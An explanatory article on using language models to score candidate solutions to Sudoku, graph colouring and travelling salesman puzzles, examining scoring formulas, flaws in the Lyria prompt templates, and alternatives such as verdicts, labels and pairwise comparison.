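# Using a language model to score candidate solutions to Sudoku, graph colouring and travelling salesman puzzles

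## What the judge is asked to do, and why anyone would ask it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. People mostly use such models to write and to answer questions, but a model can also grade. Someone gives it a puzzle and a proposed answer, called a candidate solution, and asks for a number from 0 to 100 for how close the answer is to being correct. A model used this way is called a numeric judge. The candidate solution may be right, partly right or not even in the proper form. In most subjects, nobody can say for certain what the score should be, but for Sudoku, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem, a short program called a checker can compute most or all of it exactly, so anyone can compare the judge's score with the true one.

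In *Lyria*, Tang, Nuamah and Belle (2025) asked language models for this kind of score on these three puzzles. Lyria is a search method. A model proposes a batch of candidates, and either a checker or a language model scores each one. The better candidates are more likely to survive into the next round, where the method mixes and alters them.

### The puzzles and their candidates

Sudoku asks the player to fill a grid so that every row, column and box contains each digit once, without changing the digits already printed. The usual grid has nine rows. A four-row version, with the digits 1 to 4 and two-by-two boxes, works the same way:

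```
1 . . 4
. 4 1 .
2 . . 3
. 3 2 .
```

Dots mark the blanks. The only solution has the rows 1 2 3 4, 3 4 1 2, 2 1 4 3 and 4 3 2 1. A candidate is four such lines of text with no dots. Suppose a candidate gives the first row as 1 3 2 4 and is otherwise right. All four rows still pass, but the second column now has two 3s, the third column has two 2s, and each of the upper boxes has a repeated digit. Swapping two neighbouring digits has broken the rule for four of the twelve rows, columns and boxes, and each broken rule counts as a violation.

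A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. To colour it, the solver gives every vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Tang and colleagues write a graph as a square table, with "y" where two vertices share an edge and "n" where they do not. A candidate is a list of colours in vertex order. For example, a graph might have four vertices numbered 0 to 3, edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 and 2–3, and three available colours numbered 0 to 2. The list 0,1,2,0 is a correct colouring of this graph, but 0,1,2,2 has one violation because vertices 2 and 3 share an edge and have the same colour.

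The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once, given a table of distances between cities. For example, four cities, numbered in order, might sit at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 km and 4 km. The shortest trip, 0,1,2,3,0, goes around the outside and is 14 km long. The candidate 0,2,1,3,0 also visits every city, but it is 18 km long because it uses both 5 km diagonals and both 4 km sides. The candidate 0,1,2,0 is only 12 km long, but it leaves out city 3, so a judge that scored length alone would wrongly rank it first.

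Tang and colleagues used fifty somewhat larger instances of each puzzle: ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku grids with 40 blanks, nine-vertex graphs with three colours, and ten-city tours.

### Three jobs inside one score

The judge has to do three things to produce a single score. First, it checks the syntax to see whether the candidate has the required form. A list of three colours for a four-vertex graph fails this check before the judge examines any of the graph's edges. Second, it finds and counts the violations. Third, it uses a formula to turn the counts into a number.

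In *Lyria*, the model must do the whole evaluation in one reply. For Sudoku, it gives a malformed grid 0.0. Otherwise, it counts the correct rows, columns and boxes and combines the three shares using a cube root. For a travelling salesman tour, it must also work out the length of the shortest route itself. It may reason at any length but must end with one decimal number.

When that number is wrong, it does not show which step the judge got wrong, and different mistakes need different fixes. For the faulty Sudoku grid above, suppose the agreed score is the percentage of rows, columns and boxes that pass. Eight of twelve pass, so the true score is about 67. A judge that returns 75 may have missed one of the bad boxes, counted correctly but divided wrongly, or ignored the formula and given a general impression.

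A language model can evaluate a candidate solution correctly and still judge it wrongly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They showed the model expressions that all equalled 24 and asked it to evaluate each one before judging it. GPT-4 got 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some expressions that it had evaluated correctly.

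### Verdicts, scores and two kinds of error

A verdict is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a candidate is correct, while a score places the candidate on a scale. Tang and colleagues wanted a score because a search method has to choose the better of two wrong candidates to build on, and a verdict would reject a nearly finished grid and a hopeless one alike. In graph colouring, however, a high score doesn't mean that a candidate is probably correct. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coloured graphs inside Lyria, its fifty colourings had an average true score of 97 out of 100, but none was correct.

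A judge can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are correct, and a judge accepts 15 of those and 8 of the wrong ones. It has rejected 5 of the 20 correct candidates, a false negative rate of 25%, and accepted 8 of the 80 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 10%. It is right 87 times in 100, compared with 80 for a judge that rejects every candidate without reading it.

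### Solving and checking

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the Computational Complexity blog dated 3 December 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains why some problems are hard to solve by imagining a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a program can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs. Colouring a graph with three colours, the travelling salesman problem and Sudoku on grids of unlimited size belong to the same family of tens of thousands of problems. A fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though Fortnow believes there is none.

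"Hard" here refers to how difficult the puzzles become as they grow. Nine vertices and three colours allow 19,683 colourings, and ten cities allow 181,440 different tours. A computer can run through either list quickly, which is how Tang and colleagues found their shortest tours. A solving program can also handle ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku easily. With 100 vertices and three colours, though, the number of colourings has 48 digits, while checking any one of them still means looking at no more than 4,950 edges.

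Writers often used to add that these problems need exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies with each added element. Much of the support for that claim came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT, and OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In practice, solving these problems is still harder than checking a solution. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm does not improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

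Tours need more care than grids and colourings. One pass along the list is enough to confirm that a tour visits every city once and to add up its length, but confirming that it is the shortest tour is much harder. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that deciding whether a shorter tour than a given one exists is one of the hard problems in Fortnow's family. They start from a graph of *n* vertices and a path that follows edges through every vertex once, but whose two ends are not joined by an edge. They set the distance between two vertices to 1 if an edge joins them and 2 if not, so closing the path gives a tour of length *n* + 1. A shorter tour exists exactly when the graph contains a closed loop that follows edges through every vertex once, and deciding whether it does is hard even when the path is given.

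A shorter tour, once found, quickly proves that the first one was not the best. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to prove, in every case, that no shorter tour exists. Verifying that one tour of Sweden was the shortest possible took 84.8 processor-years of computing time, according to the University of Waterloo. A "correct" tour can therefore mean one that is valid, or one that is both valid and the shortest. Tang and colleagues use the stricter meaning, which makes a tour much harder to judge than a colouring.

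### Whether the ease carries over to a language model

One argument for model judges is that, if checking is easier than solving, a model that cannot find a colouring may still recognise a good one. It might even improve its own work by judging its own attempts, which is called self-verification. Stechly and colleagues trace much of the optimism about self-verification to this reasoning, but they doubt it. Computational complexity counts the steps that a suitable algorithm needs, and a language model may not run that algorithm. If the model is doing something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data, then the formal difficulty of a task should have little bearing on how well the model does it.

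Besides colouring and the Game of 24, they tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and on Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle in obfuscated wording. A program that checks plans does the same work in both, but GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 15% of the correct plans in the plain version and 97% in the obfuscated one. Complexity cannot account for that difference, since only the wording changed. GPT-4 also rejected nearly all the correct colourings it was given, although a program can check a colouring with a single loop over the edges.

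The objection does not hold for a model that writes out the edges one by one and compares two colours each time. Such a model is carrying out the checker's loop in text, so the number of steps matters again, as does the reliability of each step. The nine-vertex graphs in *Lyria* have 18 edges on average. A judge that reads each edge correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets through all 18 without a mistake only about 83% of the time. One imagined clash is enough to make it reject a correct colouring, but if a bad colouring has several clashes, the judge can miss one and still reach the right verdict. Careful but imperfect reading could therefore produce many false negatives, even in a model that does not rely on retrieval. Whether a model follows the procedure and how often it makes mistakes have to be established for each model, and results for GPT-4, a model from 2023, do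 not settle either question for the models of late 2026.

The information the judge is given also matters. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish judging from matching. A judge sees a question and a response and must decide whether the response is correct. A matcher also sees a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, the model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the true grades at 0.72 as a judge and 0.98 as a matcher, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

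Matching would suit Sudoku, where a proper puzzle has one solution, but it fits the other two puzzles poorly. The four-vertex graph above has twelve correct colourings, and storing one would give a matcher little help in recognising the other eleven. Every tour also has an equivalent that runs in the opposite direction. Chandak and colleagues point out that when the task is to produce a graph with some property, checking the property directly can be simpler than comparing with a reference. The MATH result also makes judging a colouring look harder than it is, because judging an answer to a mathematics problem often means solving the problem again, which judging a colouring does not require.

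### Why use a model when a short program would do

Tang and colleagues defend using a model as the judge when a checker is "unavailable or costly to obtain". This is a weak reason for their own three puzzles, because they had written checkers for all of them and their search worked substantially better with a checker's scores than with a model's. It is a stronger reason for someone who cannot program, or who does not want to build a tool for a one-off puzzle.

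The case for using a language model is stronger when the rules exist only in prose. In exam scheduling, a common practical use of graph colouring, exams are the vertices, time slots are the colours, and an edge joins two exams that share a student. But a real request may arrive as an email, with a remark that one lecturer would rather avoid mornings. A programmer must decide which sentences are rules, which are preferences and how much each counts before writing code to score a schedule. A language model can use the email as written, but it has to make the same decisions, and it may make them without stating them and differently each time.

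Researchers mostly have another motive. They use the puzzles as stand-ins for tasks that have no checker. Stechly and colleagues chose their test problems as proxies for harder reasoning. They could generate unlimited new instances, which a model is less likely to have seen in training, and grade every verdict exactly. Creative writing can't be graded this way because it has no formal notion of correctness. Stechly and colleagues also argue that any other reasoning task must contain components that draw on the same abilities, or else it tests only recall.

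Puzzle scoring is a better proxy for other marking tasks when the judge fails than when it succeeds. If a judge cannot count the clashes in a graph with 18 edges, we have little reason to trust its count of the errors in a long legal argument. But a judge that counts clashes perfectly has shown that it can apply an explicit rule to a short text, and marking an essay may require very little of that ability.

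## Defining the correct score first

Checking a language model's score for a candidate solution requires a correct score to compare it with. Researchers must choose the formula for that correct score before they query the model, and several formulas can be reasonable when a candidate is only partly right. Tang and colleagues gave each puzzle a correctness test, which returns 1 or 0, and a graded score from 0 to 100. They prompted the model to compute much the same formulas, so any fault in a formula carries over to the model's scores.

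### Sudoku

Let R, C and B be the numbers of rows, columns and boxes that contain every digit from 1 to 9. The basic score is the share of all 27 that pass:

score = 100 × (R + C + B) / 27

Lyria's search uses a stricter version, the geometric mean of the three separate shares:

penalised score = 100 × ∛(R/9 × C/9 × B/9)

This version multiplies the shares, so one very low share lowers the result much more than it would lower an ordinary average. Tang and colleagues chose it so that a candidate could not score well by getting the rows and columns right but the boxes wrong. The score of the faulty four-row grid described earlier drops from 66.7 to 63.0.

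The table applies both formulas to five candidates for a nine-by-nine puzzle. The first four are altered copies of the solution.

| Candidate | Cells that differ from the solution | Rows, columns, boxes that pass | Score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong cell | 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Two neighbours swapped, same row and box | 2 | 9, 7, 9 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Every 1 changed to a 2 | 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
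| Every 1 exchanged with every 2 | 18 | 9, 9, 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Nine identical rows, 1 to 9 | 72 | 9, 0, 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

The penalty is useful because it removes marks that a candidate can earn without any thought about the puzzle. The grid of identical rows, with 1 to 9 written nine times, earns a third of the marks on the basic score. In some cases the penalty removes too much, since a zero in one group also cancels the marks from the other two.

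Neither formula measures how many cells are wrong. Swapping two neighbouring cells in the same row and box makes both wrong, but the grid scores higher than one with a single wrong cell because the row and box still contain every digit. Changing every 1 to a 2 makes only nine of the 81 cells wrong, but every row, column and box contains one of those cells, so all 27 fail.

The formulas also can't produce a score just below 100, because a full grid can't have exactly one failing row, column or box. If all nine rows pass, each digit appears nine times in the grid. If eight columns also pass, they contain eight of those appearances, so the ninth column must contain each digit once and pass too. The same argument works for rows and boxes. Any faulty grid therefore fails in at least two of the 27, and the highest score below 100 is 92.6, or 92.0 with the penalty, so a judge that returns 96 has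 made a mistake.

### The missing test for clues

The fourth candidate in the table has a perfect score, even though it contradicts every 1 and every 2 printed in the puzzle. The formulas that Tang and colleagues give for Sudoku, including the one for correctness, use only the finished grid, not the clues, so any valid grid gets a perfect score for any puzzle.

Valid grids are easy to make. A generator in *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training tasks that programs can check, starts from one solved Sudoku and produces others by swapping rows within a band of three and relabelling the digits. A model that had memorised a single solved grid could submit it for all fifty of Lyria's puzzles and score 100 each time. Lyria's search would return that grid, because it stops as soon as a candidate reaches 100. The software behind the published results may well compare candidates with the clues, but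 a checker built from the formulas alone will not.

Checking for altered clues takes a few lines of code. The Sudoku checker in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) checks for both altered clues and repeated digits. If the score is graded, the designer must also decide how much an altered clue should lower it. Scoring the whole candidate 0, as if it were malformed, is simple and hard to exploit, but it heavily penalises a model that miscopied one digit.

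Another way to score a grid is by the share of initially empty cells that the model filled correctly, as *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) does for four-by-four puzzles. Including the clues would inflate the score. Lyria's puzzles have 41 clues and 40 blanks, so a candidate that copied the clues and got every blank wrong would score 51 on a count of all 81 cells, but 0 on a count of the blanks. A candidate with one wrong blank would score 97.5 on the blanks. This score follows the number of mistakes more closely than the formulas for rows, columns and boxes do, but it needs a stored solution. It also ignores the cells that hold the clues, so it still needs a separate test for altered clues.

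### What counts as one violation

Even an exact count of violations depends on what the checker counts. *Soft Constraints of Difference and Equality* (Hebrard, Marx and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard measures of how badly a list breaks the rule that all its values must differ: the number of values that would have to change, and the number of equal pairs. For the list a, a, a, a, b, b, c, the first measure gives four, since three of the a's and one b must change. The second gives seven, because the four a's form six equal pairs and the two b's form one more.

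The two measures can also rank lists differently. The lists a, b, a, b and a, b, b, b each need two changes, but the first has two equal pairs and the second has three.

Sudoku adds a third possibility, counting how many of the 27 rows, columns and boxes fail. Suppose one cell in a solved grid is wrongly changed to a 7. Its row, column and box each already had a 7, so all three now fail. There are also three conflicting pairs of cells, or two if the 7 already in the box is in the same row or column as the wrong cell. Only one cell needs to change. A prompt that asks for "the number of violations" can therefore have three defensible answers even when a single cell is wrong. If the checker returns 3 and the judge returns 2, the judge may have correctly counted conflicting pairs while the checker counted rows, columns and boxes.

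The same thing happens in graph colouring. In the four-vertex graph from earlier, with edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 and 2–3, the colouring 0,1,2,2 has one conflicting edge and 0,1,0,0 has two. Either colouring can be repaired by recolouring one vertex.

Counting the fewest changes needed to correct a solution comes closest to what people mean by "how close is it to correct". This is easy for a single Sudoku row, where the count is nine minus the number of different digits. For a whole graph, finding the fewest vertices to recolour is at least as hard as deciding whether a correct colouring exists, because the first answer would also give the second. Hebrard and colleagues stress that a program should be able to compute a measure of violation quickly from a complete assignment. Tang and colleagues count conflicting edges, which a program can do quickly.

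### Graph colouring

The basic score is the percentage of edges whose two ends have different colours. With two conflicts among 18 edges, it is 88.9.

On its own, this score has an obvious loophole: a candidate can avoid every conflict by giving each vertex its own colour. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, evidently did so. Its single attempts averaged 100 on the basic score and 0 after the penalty for extra colours. If a candidate uses *k*′ colours on *n* vertices where only *k* are allowed, the penalty is:

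penalised score = score × (1 − (*k*′ − *k*) / (*n* − *k*))

A candidate receives no penalty when *k*′ is no greater than *k*, and it scores 0 when every vertex has a different colour. With nine vertices and three allowed colours, using a fourth colour lowers the score by a sixth, so the candidate with two conflicts drops from 88.9 to 74.1.

This formula also sets how much an extra colour counts relative to a conflict. A colouring with four colours and no conflicts scores 83.3, the same as one with three colours and three conflicts. Both are wrong answers to the puzzle. But in an exam timetable, a fourth time slot may be a minor inconvenience, while three conflicts mean that some students have two exams at once. Anyone who uses the formula for a practical problem should choose this weighting deliberately.

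Colouring a graph's vertices at random with three colours gives an average score of 66.7, because each edge has a one-in-three chance of a conflict. GPT-4o-mini averaged 73 with one attempt per graph, and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 2024, averaged 73 and 74, so all three did only slightly better than chance.

Some graphs may have no colouring that can score 100. Tang and colleagues generated their graphs by joining each pair of vertices with probability one half. A graph with nine vertices has 126 groups of four vertices, and each group has a 1 in 64 chance of having all six of its edges. On average, each graph therefore has about two such groups, and each group needs four colours. Unless the researchers discarded these graphs, which they do not mention doing, many of their puzzles have no correct answer. This could help explain why no model in their experiments coloured a single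 graph correctly.

None of the colourings that GPT-4o-mini made inside Lyria counted as correct, yet on average they had conflicts on only 4% of their edges. A single conflict among 18 edges is 5.6%, so some of those colourings must have had no conflicts, and the reported zero is doubtful. The numbering of the colours may be the cause. The correctness formula accepts only the colours 0, 1 and 2, while the penalised score counts how many different colours appear, so a flawless colouring numbered 1, 2 and 3 would score 100 and still count as incorrect.

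### Tours

For a tour, let *e* be the excess distance as a fraction of the shortest possible length, capped at 3, and let *m* be the number of missing cities out of *n*. The score is the lesser of two terms:

penalised score = 100 × min(1 − *e*/3, 1 − *m*/*n*)

A complete tour that is 20% too long scores 93.3. Because the score takes the smaller term, a short route cannot make up for a missing city. The 12 km route that skipped one of four cities scores 75, although it is shorter than the best complete tour.

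With ten cities, the protection is weaker. A route that leaves out one city can still score 90, the same as a complete tour 30% too long, and beat a complete tour 40% too long. A driver with ten parcels to deliver would probably prefer the longer complete tour. The formula also penalises repeated cities only for the distance they add. The route 0,1,1,2,3,0 visits city 1 twice in a row at no extra distance, so it scores 100, but it fails the correctness test because the list is too long.

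A bigger problem is that a complete tour scores zero only if it is four times as long as the shortest one, and few tours come close to that length. The four-city rectangle has only three different tours, of 14, 16 and 18 km, which score 100, 95.2 and 90.5. Even the longest therefore gets a score that most people would read as excellent.

This compression makes large differences in the published results look small. With Qwen2.5-32B, keeping the best of 345 independent attempts gave an average score of 97, and Lyria raised it to 99. With that two-point gain, the share of tours that were the shortest possible rose from 8% to 30%, and the average excess distance fell from 9% to 4%. A judge whose scores were off by two or three points could miss this improvement, though the same error would hardly matter for Sudoku.

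One remedy is to start the scale at a more realistic point. For a task about minimising a polynomial, *RLVE* divides the candidate's improvement over a trivial answer by a reference answer's improvement over the same trivial answer. If the 18 km tour served as the trivial answer for the rectangle, the 16 km tour would score 50 instead of 95.2. The same task then raises the result to the fifth power, and another task uses the tenth power, which lowers the scores of near misses. On the tour scale, tours that are 1% and 5% too long score 99.7 and 98.3. The tenth power reduces these scores to 96.7 and 84.5. Neither change affects the ranking of complete tours of the same cities, so neither helps a checker that only has to pick the best one. The changes matter when someone averages the scores or uses them in training.

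### A graded score or plain correctness

A search needs a graded score to choose between wrong candidates. Tang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each puzzle. No model solved any puzzle, but their average penalised scores for Sudoku ranged from 0 to 39.

Another reason to give tours a graded score is that an optimisation problem may have many valid answers of different quality, and nobody may know the best one, as *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) points out. A tour 1% longer than the shortest is useful to almost anyone, yet the strict correctness test gives it the same 0 as a tour twice as long. A Sudoku grid with one wrong cell is less useful, since the user still has to find the mistake. *RLVE* gives a filled Sudoku grid 1 if it satisfies all the rules and 0 otherwise. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), which trains models on picture puzzles,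 scores a jigsaw by the fraction of tiles in the right place, but scores the choice of a picture's rotation as either right or wrong.

Graded scores can reward the wrong thing when their parts measure activity instead of quality. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trains several models to work together, one model's Sudoku reward gives a weight of 0.1 to correct format, 0.1 to a grid with no repeated digits and 0.8 to the share of the grid's cells that the latest move filled. Ignoring a further factor that multiplies the sum, a model that filled 40 blanks in a nine-by-nine grid would get about 0.60 if they were all right and 0.50 if they clashed. Most of the incentive to fill them correctly therefore has to come from a separate reward for the whole team, which is 1 for a solved grid and 0 otherwise.

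Even an accurate graded score can be a poor target for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified model that training can stall on a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if that answer is initially much more likely than the best one. In a simulation, they gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. The model first moved to the mediocre answer and stalled there. When they lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the model moved directly towards the best one.

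They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, on requests that each carried two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases with one much easier constraint, however, the model learned both quickly from half points even though the all-or-nothing reward failed.

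A colouring with one conflict among 18 edges scores 94.4, so a model could plausibly learn to produce such mediocre answers, though Shang and colleagues did not test puzzles. All-or-nothing scoring would remove the reward for these answers, but it works only if the model already produces a correct colouring occasionally. Otherwise, every candidate scores 0 and training has nothing to reinforce.

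## Writing the scoring prompt

A language model judge works from instructions in English, whereas a checker runs its formula exactly as written. The instructions can conflict with the formula or with one another, so a model that does exactly what it was asked can still return a wrong score.

### How Lyria asks for a score

Tang and colleagues wrote one scoring template for each puzzle. A template is a prompt with slots that a program fills with the puzzle's size, the puzzle and the candidate solution. All three templates follow much the same order.

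The first line describes the model as an expert who can evaluate whether a candidate is correct, or how close it is. The template then requires "correct syntax", which covers the format, and "correct semantics", which covers the rules of the puzzle. A candidate with bad syntax scores 0.0. For any other candidate, the model makes the counts and applies the formula. The colouring template supplies the number of edges, so the model only has to count the clashes and the extra colours. The tour template splits its formula into nine small steps.

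The last instructions are to avoid guessing and to put the number after the reasoning. This order makes sense because a model writes from left to right, so the number can depend on counts it has already written. If the number came first, the model would write it before doing any counting, unless it reasons before replying, as many newer models do.

The scoring templates do not require any marker around the score. If a reply ends with "88.9 out of 100", a program that takes the last number will record a score of 100. A fixed final line, such as "score: 88.9", avoids this.

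### Instructions that conflict

The table compares the scores that a judge would give if it followed the templates literally with the true scores.

| Candidate | Score from the instructions | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of the four-city rectangle, 0,1,2,3,0 | 0 | 100 |
| Route that skips city 3, 0,1,2,0 | 66.7 | 75 |
| Nine vertices, four colours, no clashes | 0 | 83.3 |
| Flawless three-colouring with the colours numbered 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 100 |
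| Sudoku grid of nine identical rows | above 0 | 0 |

The tour template asks for a list that starts and ends at city 0 and has as many entries as there are cities. A round trip of four cities needs five entries, because city 0 appears twice. Every complete tour therefore fails the format test and scores 0. The route 0,1,2,0 has the required four entries, so it passes even though it skips city 3. With ten cities, a strict judge would give the best tour a score of 0 and could give 89 to a route that skips a city.

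The incomplete route's score is also slightly off. The template divides the number of missing cities by "the length of the path - 1", while the checker divides by the number of cities. These divisors are equal for a list of the proper length but not for a shorter one. "Length" could also mean distance, in which case the judge would divide by 11 for this 12 km route and return 90.9.

A model may ignore such a mistake. Tang and colleagues gave the same impossible instruction to the models that produced the tours. It asked for a ten-entry list that starts and ends at city 0, which must leave out at least one of the ten cities. Yet GPT-4o-mini's single attempts left out an average of zero cities, rounded to the nearest whole number. It evidently ignored the number of entries and wrote the tours the designers wanted. Qwen2.5-7B left out five cities on average, which is too many for the faulty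 instruction alone to explain. A capable judge might also ignore the mistake, but its scores would then depend on how it resolves the conflict, which may vary from one attempt to the next.

The colouring template treats an extra colour as both a format failure and a minor fault. With three colours, the format rule allows only 0, 1 and 2, so a candidate that uses colour 3 scores 0. The formula that follows deducts only a sixth for one extra colour on nine vertices. If the judge applies the format rule first, this deduction never matters, because a candidate that passes can't have more than three colours. The checker's formula applies the deduction but not the format rule, so it gives full marks to a flawless colouring that uses colours 1, 2 and 3, while a judge that follows the format rule gives it 0.

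The templates also discourage scores of 0. For colourings and tours, the judge should mostly avoid 0.0 unless it is very sure, and for Sudoku it should mostly keep 0.0 for a bad format. Tang and colleagues presumably wanted to stop the judge from giving every wrong candidate 0, which would leave the search with no basis for choosing between them. But 0 is sometimes the true score, as it was for all fifty of Mistral-7B's single attempts at colouring. Under these instructions, a judge that was only fairly sure of its arithmetic would have scored them higher.

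The Sudoku template also keeps scores above 0 by adding an amount called delta to each of the three shares before multiplying them, but it doesn't give delta's value. If delta were 0.01, the grid of identical rows would score 4.7 instead of 0, and a correct grid would score 101. The template first ties the score to the number of "correct numbers", then defines it by the number of correct rows, columns and boxes. A grid with one wrong cell has 80 of 81 numbers right, or 98.8%, but its true score is 88.9. None of the template's rules covers the clues, so a judge that applies the standard rules of Sudoku and lowers the score for an altered clue will disagree with a checker that ignores clues.

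Tang and colleagues say that their search did worse with a model as the judge because models fail to score correctly. Their experiment can't show how much of this failure came from the models and how much from the prompts. In the printed prompt template for graph colouring, the slot for the graph lacks the braces that mark the other slots. This may be a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the model never received the graph.

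A designer can find most of these faults before using a model by applying the prompt by hand to a perfect candidate, a hopeless one and one with a single error, then comparing the results with the checker's.

### Verdicts and labels

The simplest alternative to a score is a verdict. For the Game of 24, *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023) shows the model finished answers and asks it to reply "sure" or "impossible". The prompt includes examples of right and wrong answers. One of the wrong ones is (13 − 4) × (10 − 9), which equals 9 instead of 24. A similar prompt in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) specifies that a correct answer must use each given number exactly once, use no other numbers, have correct arithmetic and reach 24. A verdict needs no formula, and the judge can stop at the first violation. This makes it a good final test, though it can't rank two wrong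 candidates.

Coarse labels are a middle option between a verdict and a score. Tree of Thoughts, a search method from 2023, uses them to judge unfinished attempts at the Game of 24. At each step, the model combines some of the numbers, and a judge then labels the remaining ones "sure", "likely" or "impossible" according to whether they can still make 24. According to *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walkthrough that rebuilds the method in code, a program converts "sure" to 20, "likely" to 1 and "impossible" to 0.001, values marked "ad hoc" in the code. The judge labels each attempt three times, the program adds up the values, and the search keeps the five attempts with the highest totals.

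The large value for "sure" is justified because a judge that says "sure" has normally found a way to make 24, while one that says "impossible" may have missed it. In the walkthrough, one attempt left the numbers 1, 2 and 8, which make 24 as (1 + 2) × 8. Its total was 21.001, so the three replies must have been one of each label. Only the "sure" reply was right, but its value was large enough to keep the attempt near the top.

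Other values would change the ranking. *interwhen* (2026) has a fourth label, "possible", and gives "sure" 9, "likely" 7, "possible" 5 and "impossible" 1. With the Tree of Thoughts values, an attempt with one "sure" and two "impossible" replies totals 20.002 and beats an attempt with three "likely" replies, which totals 3. Adding the *interwhen* values in the same way would give totals of 11 and 21, so the second attempt would win. The choice of values matters less when the judge replies only once, because both scales put the labels in the same order.

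With labels, the model doesn't have to choose between scores like 71 and 74, but many attempts get the same score. At the first step of the walkthrough's example, five of the seven attempts tied at 0.003. The search kept three of them only because they came first in the list.

The examples in a prompt also affect what the labels mean. One common example, which *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) also uses, labels 5, 7 and 8 "likely" to make 24 after two calculations because they are "within a reasonable range". Checking every combination shows that they can't make 24. The walkthrough's prompt also labels 5, 6 and 6 "likely" after two attempts, although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. Such examples teach the judge to stop early and guess. Guessing may be acceptable for an unfinished attempt, but the clashes in a finished colouring can be counted, so its labels should stand for definite counts, such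 as no clashes, one or two, and three or more.

### Comparing two candidates

A judge can also pick the better of two candidates. Lyria could use this for part of its search. It fills some of the places in each new generation by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the one with the higher score, so only their order matters.

Comparing two candidates can be easier than scoring one. The judge can pick the shorter of two complete tours without being given the shortest possible distance. If two colourings differ at only one vertex, the judge only has to check the edges that meet there, which is about four of the 18 in one of Lyria's graphs. But the better of two candidates may still be wrong, so comparisons alone wouldn't be enough to determine when Lyria should stop.

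In *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested scoring against comparing with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used 100 Game of 24 problems and 30 small Sudokus, ten each with three, four and five rows. The model proposed partial solutions and judged which to continue. They tried four versions of the search. The first scored each partial solution once, and the second compared partial solutions instead of scoring them. The third scored each one several times and took the majority result. The fourth scored each one once but could return to partial solutions it had passed over.

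| Method | Game of 24 solved | Sudokus solved | Cost per Sudoku, relative to single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 34.3% | 60.0% | 1 |
| Comparisons | 36.3% | 65.6% | 0.5 |
| Repeated scores | 40.0% | 66.7% | 2.2 |
| Single scores, with returns | 39.0% | 72.2% | 0.8 |

Comparing took less computation for Sudoku, but the evidence that it was more accurate is weak. Zhang and colleagues ran each Sudoku three times, for 90 attempts per method. Comparing solved 59 and single scoring solved 54, and four of the five extra successes came from the three-row grids. On the Game of 24, comparing gained two points, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs with single scores. On both puzzles, letting the search return to earlier partial solutions helped more than comparing did.

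The experiment also measured how often the search found a solution, which is only an indirect test of the judge. The grids still had blanks, and a separate step removed grids with repeated digits, so the search didn't depend on the judge alone to catch violations. The Sudoku comparison prompts instructed the model to reply with only "1" or "2", so it couldn't write out a count. Zhang and colleagues show a few chosen Sudoku examples in which the model gave wrong scores but compared the same grids correctly. These examples can't show how often that happens, and a newer model that counts before it answers might do well at both scoring and comparing.

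### Listing violations and leaving the arithmetic to a program

Tang and colleagues also wrote templates that ask for a list of errors instead of a score. For Sudoku, the judge gives the row and column of each wrong number and whether the conflict is in a row, column or box. For a colouring, it gives the two vertices of each clashing edge and their shared colour, then the number of extra colours. For a tour, it lists the missing cities and gives the excess distance. Lyria passes these lists and the scores to the model that combines or alters candidates.

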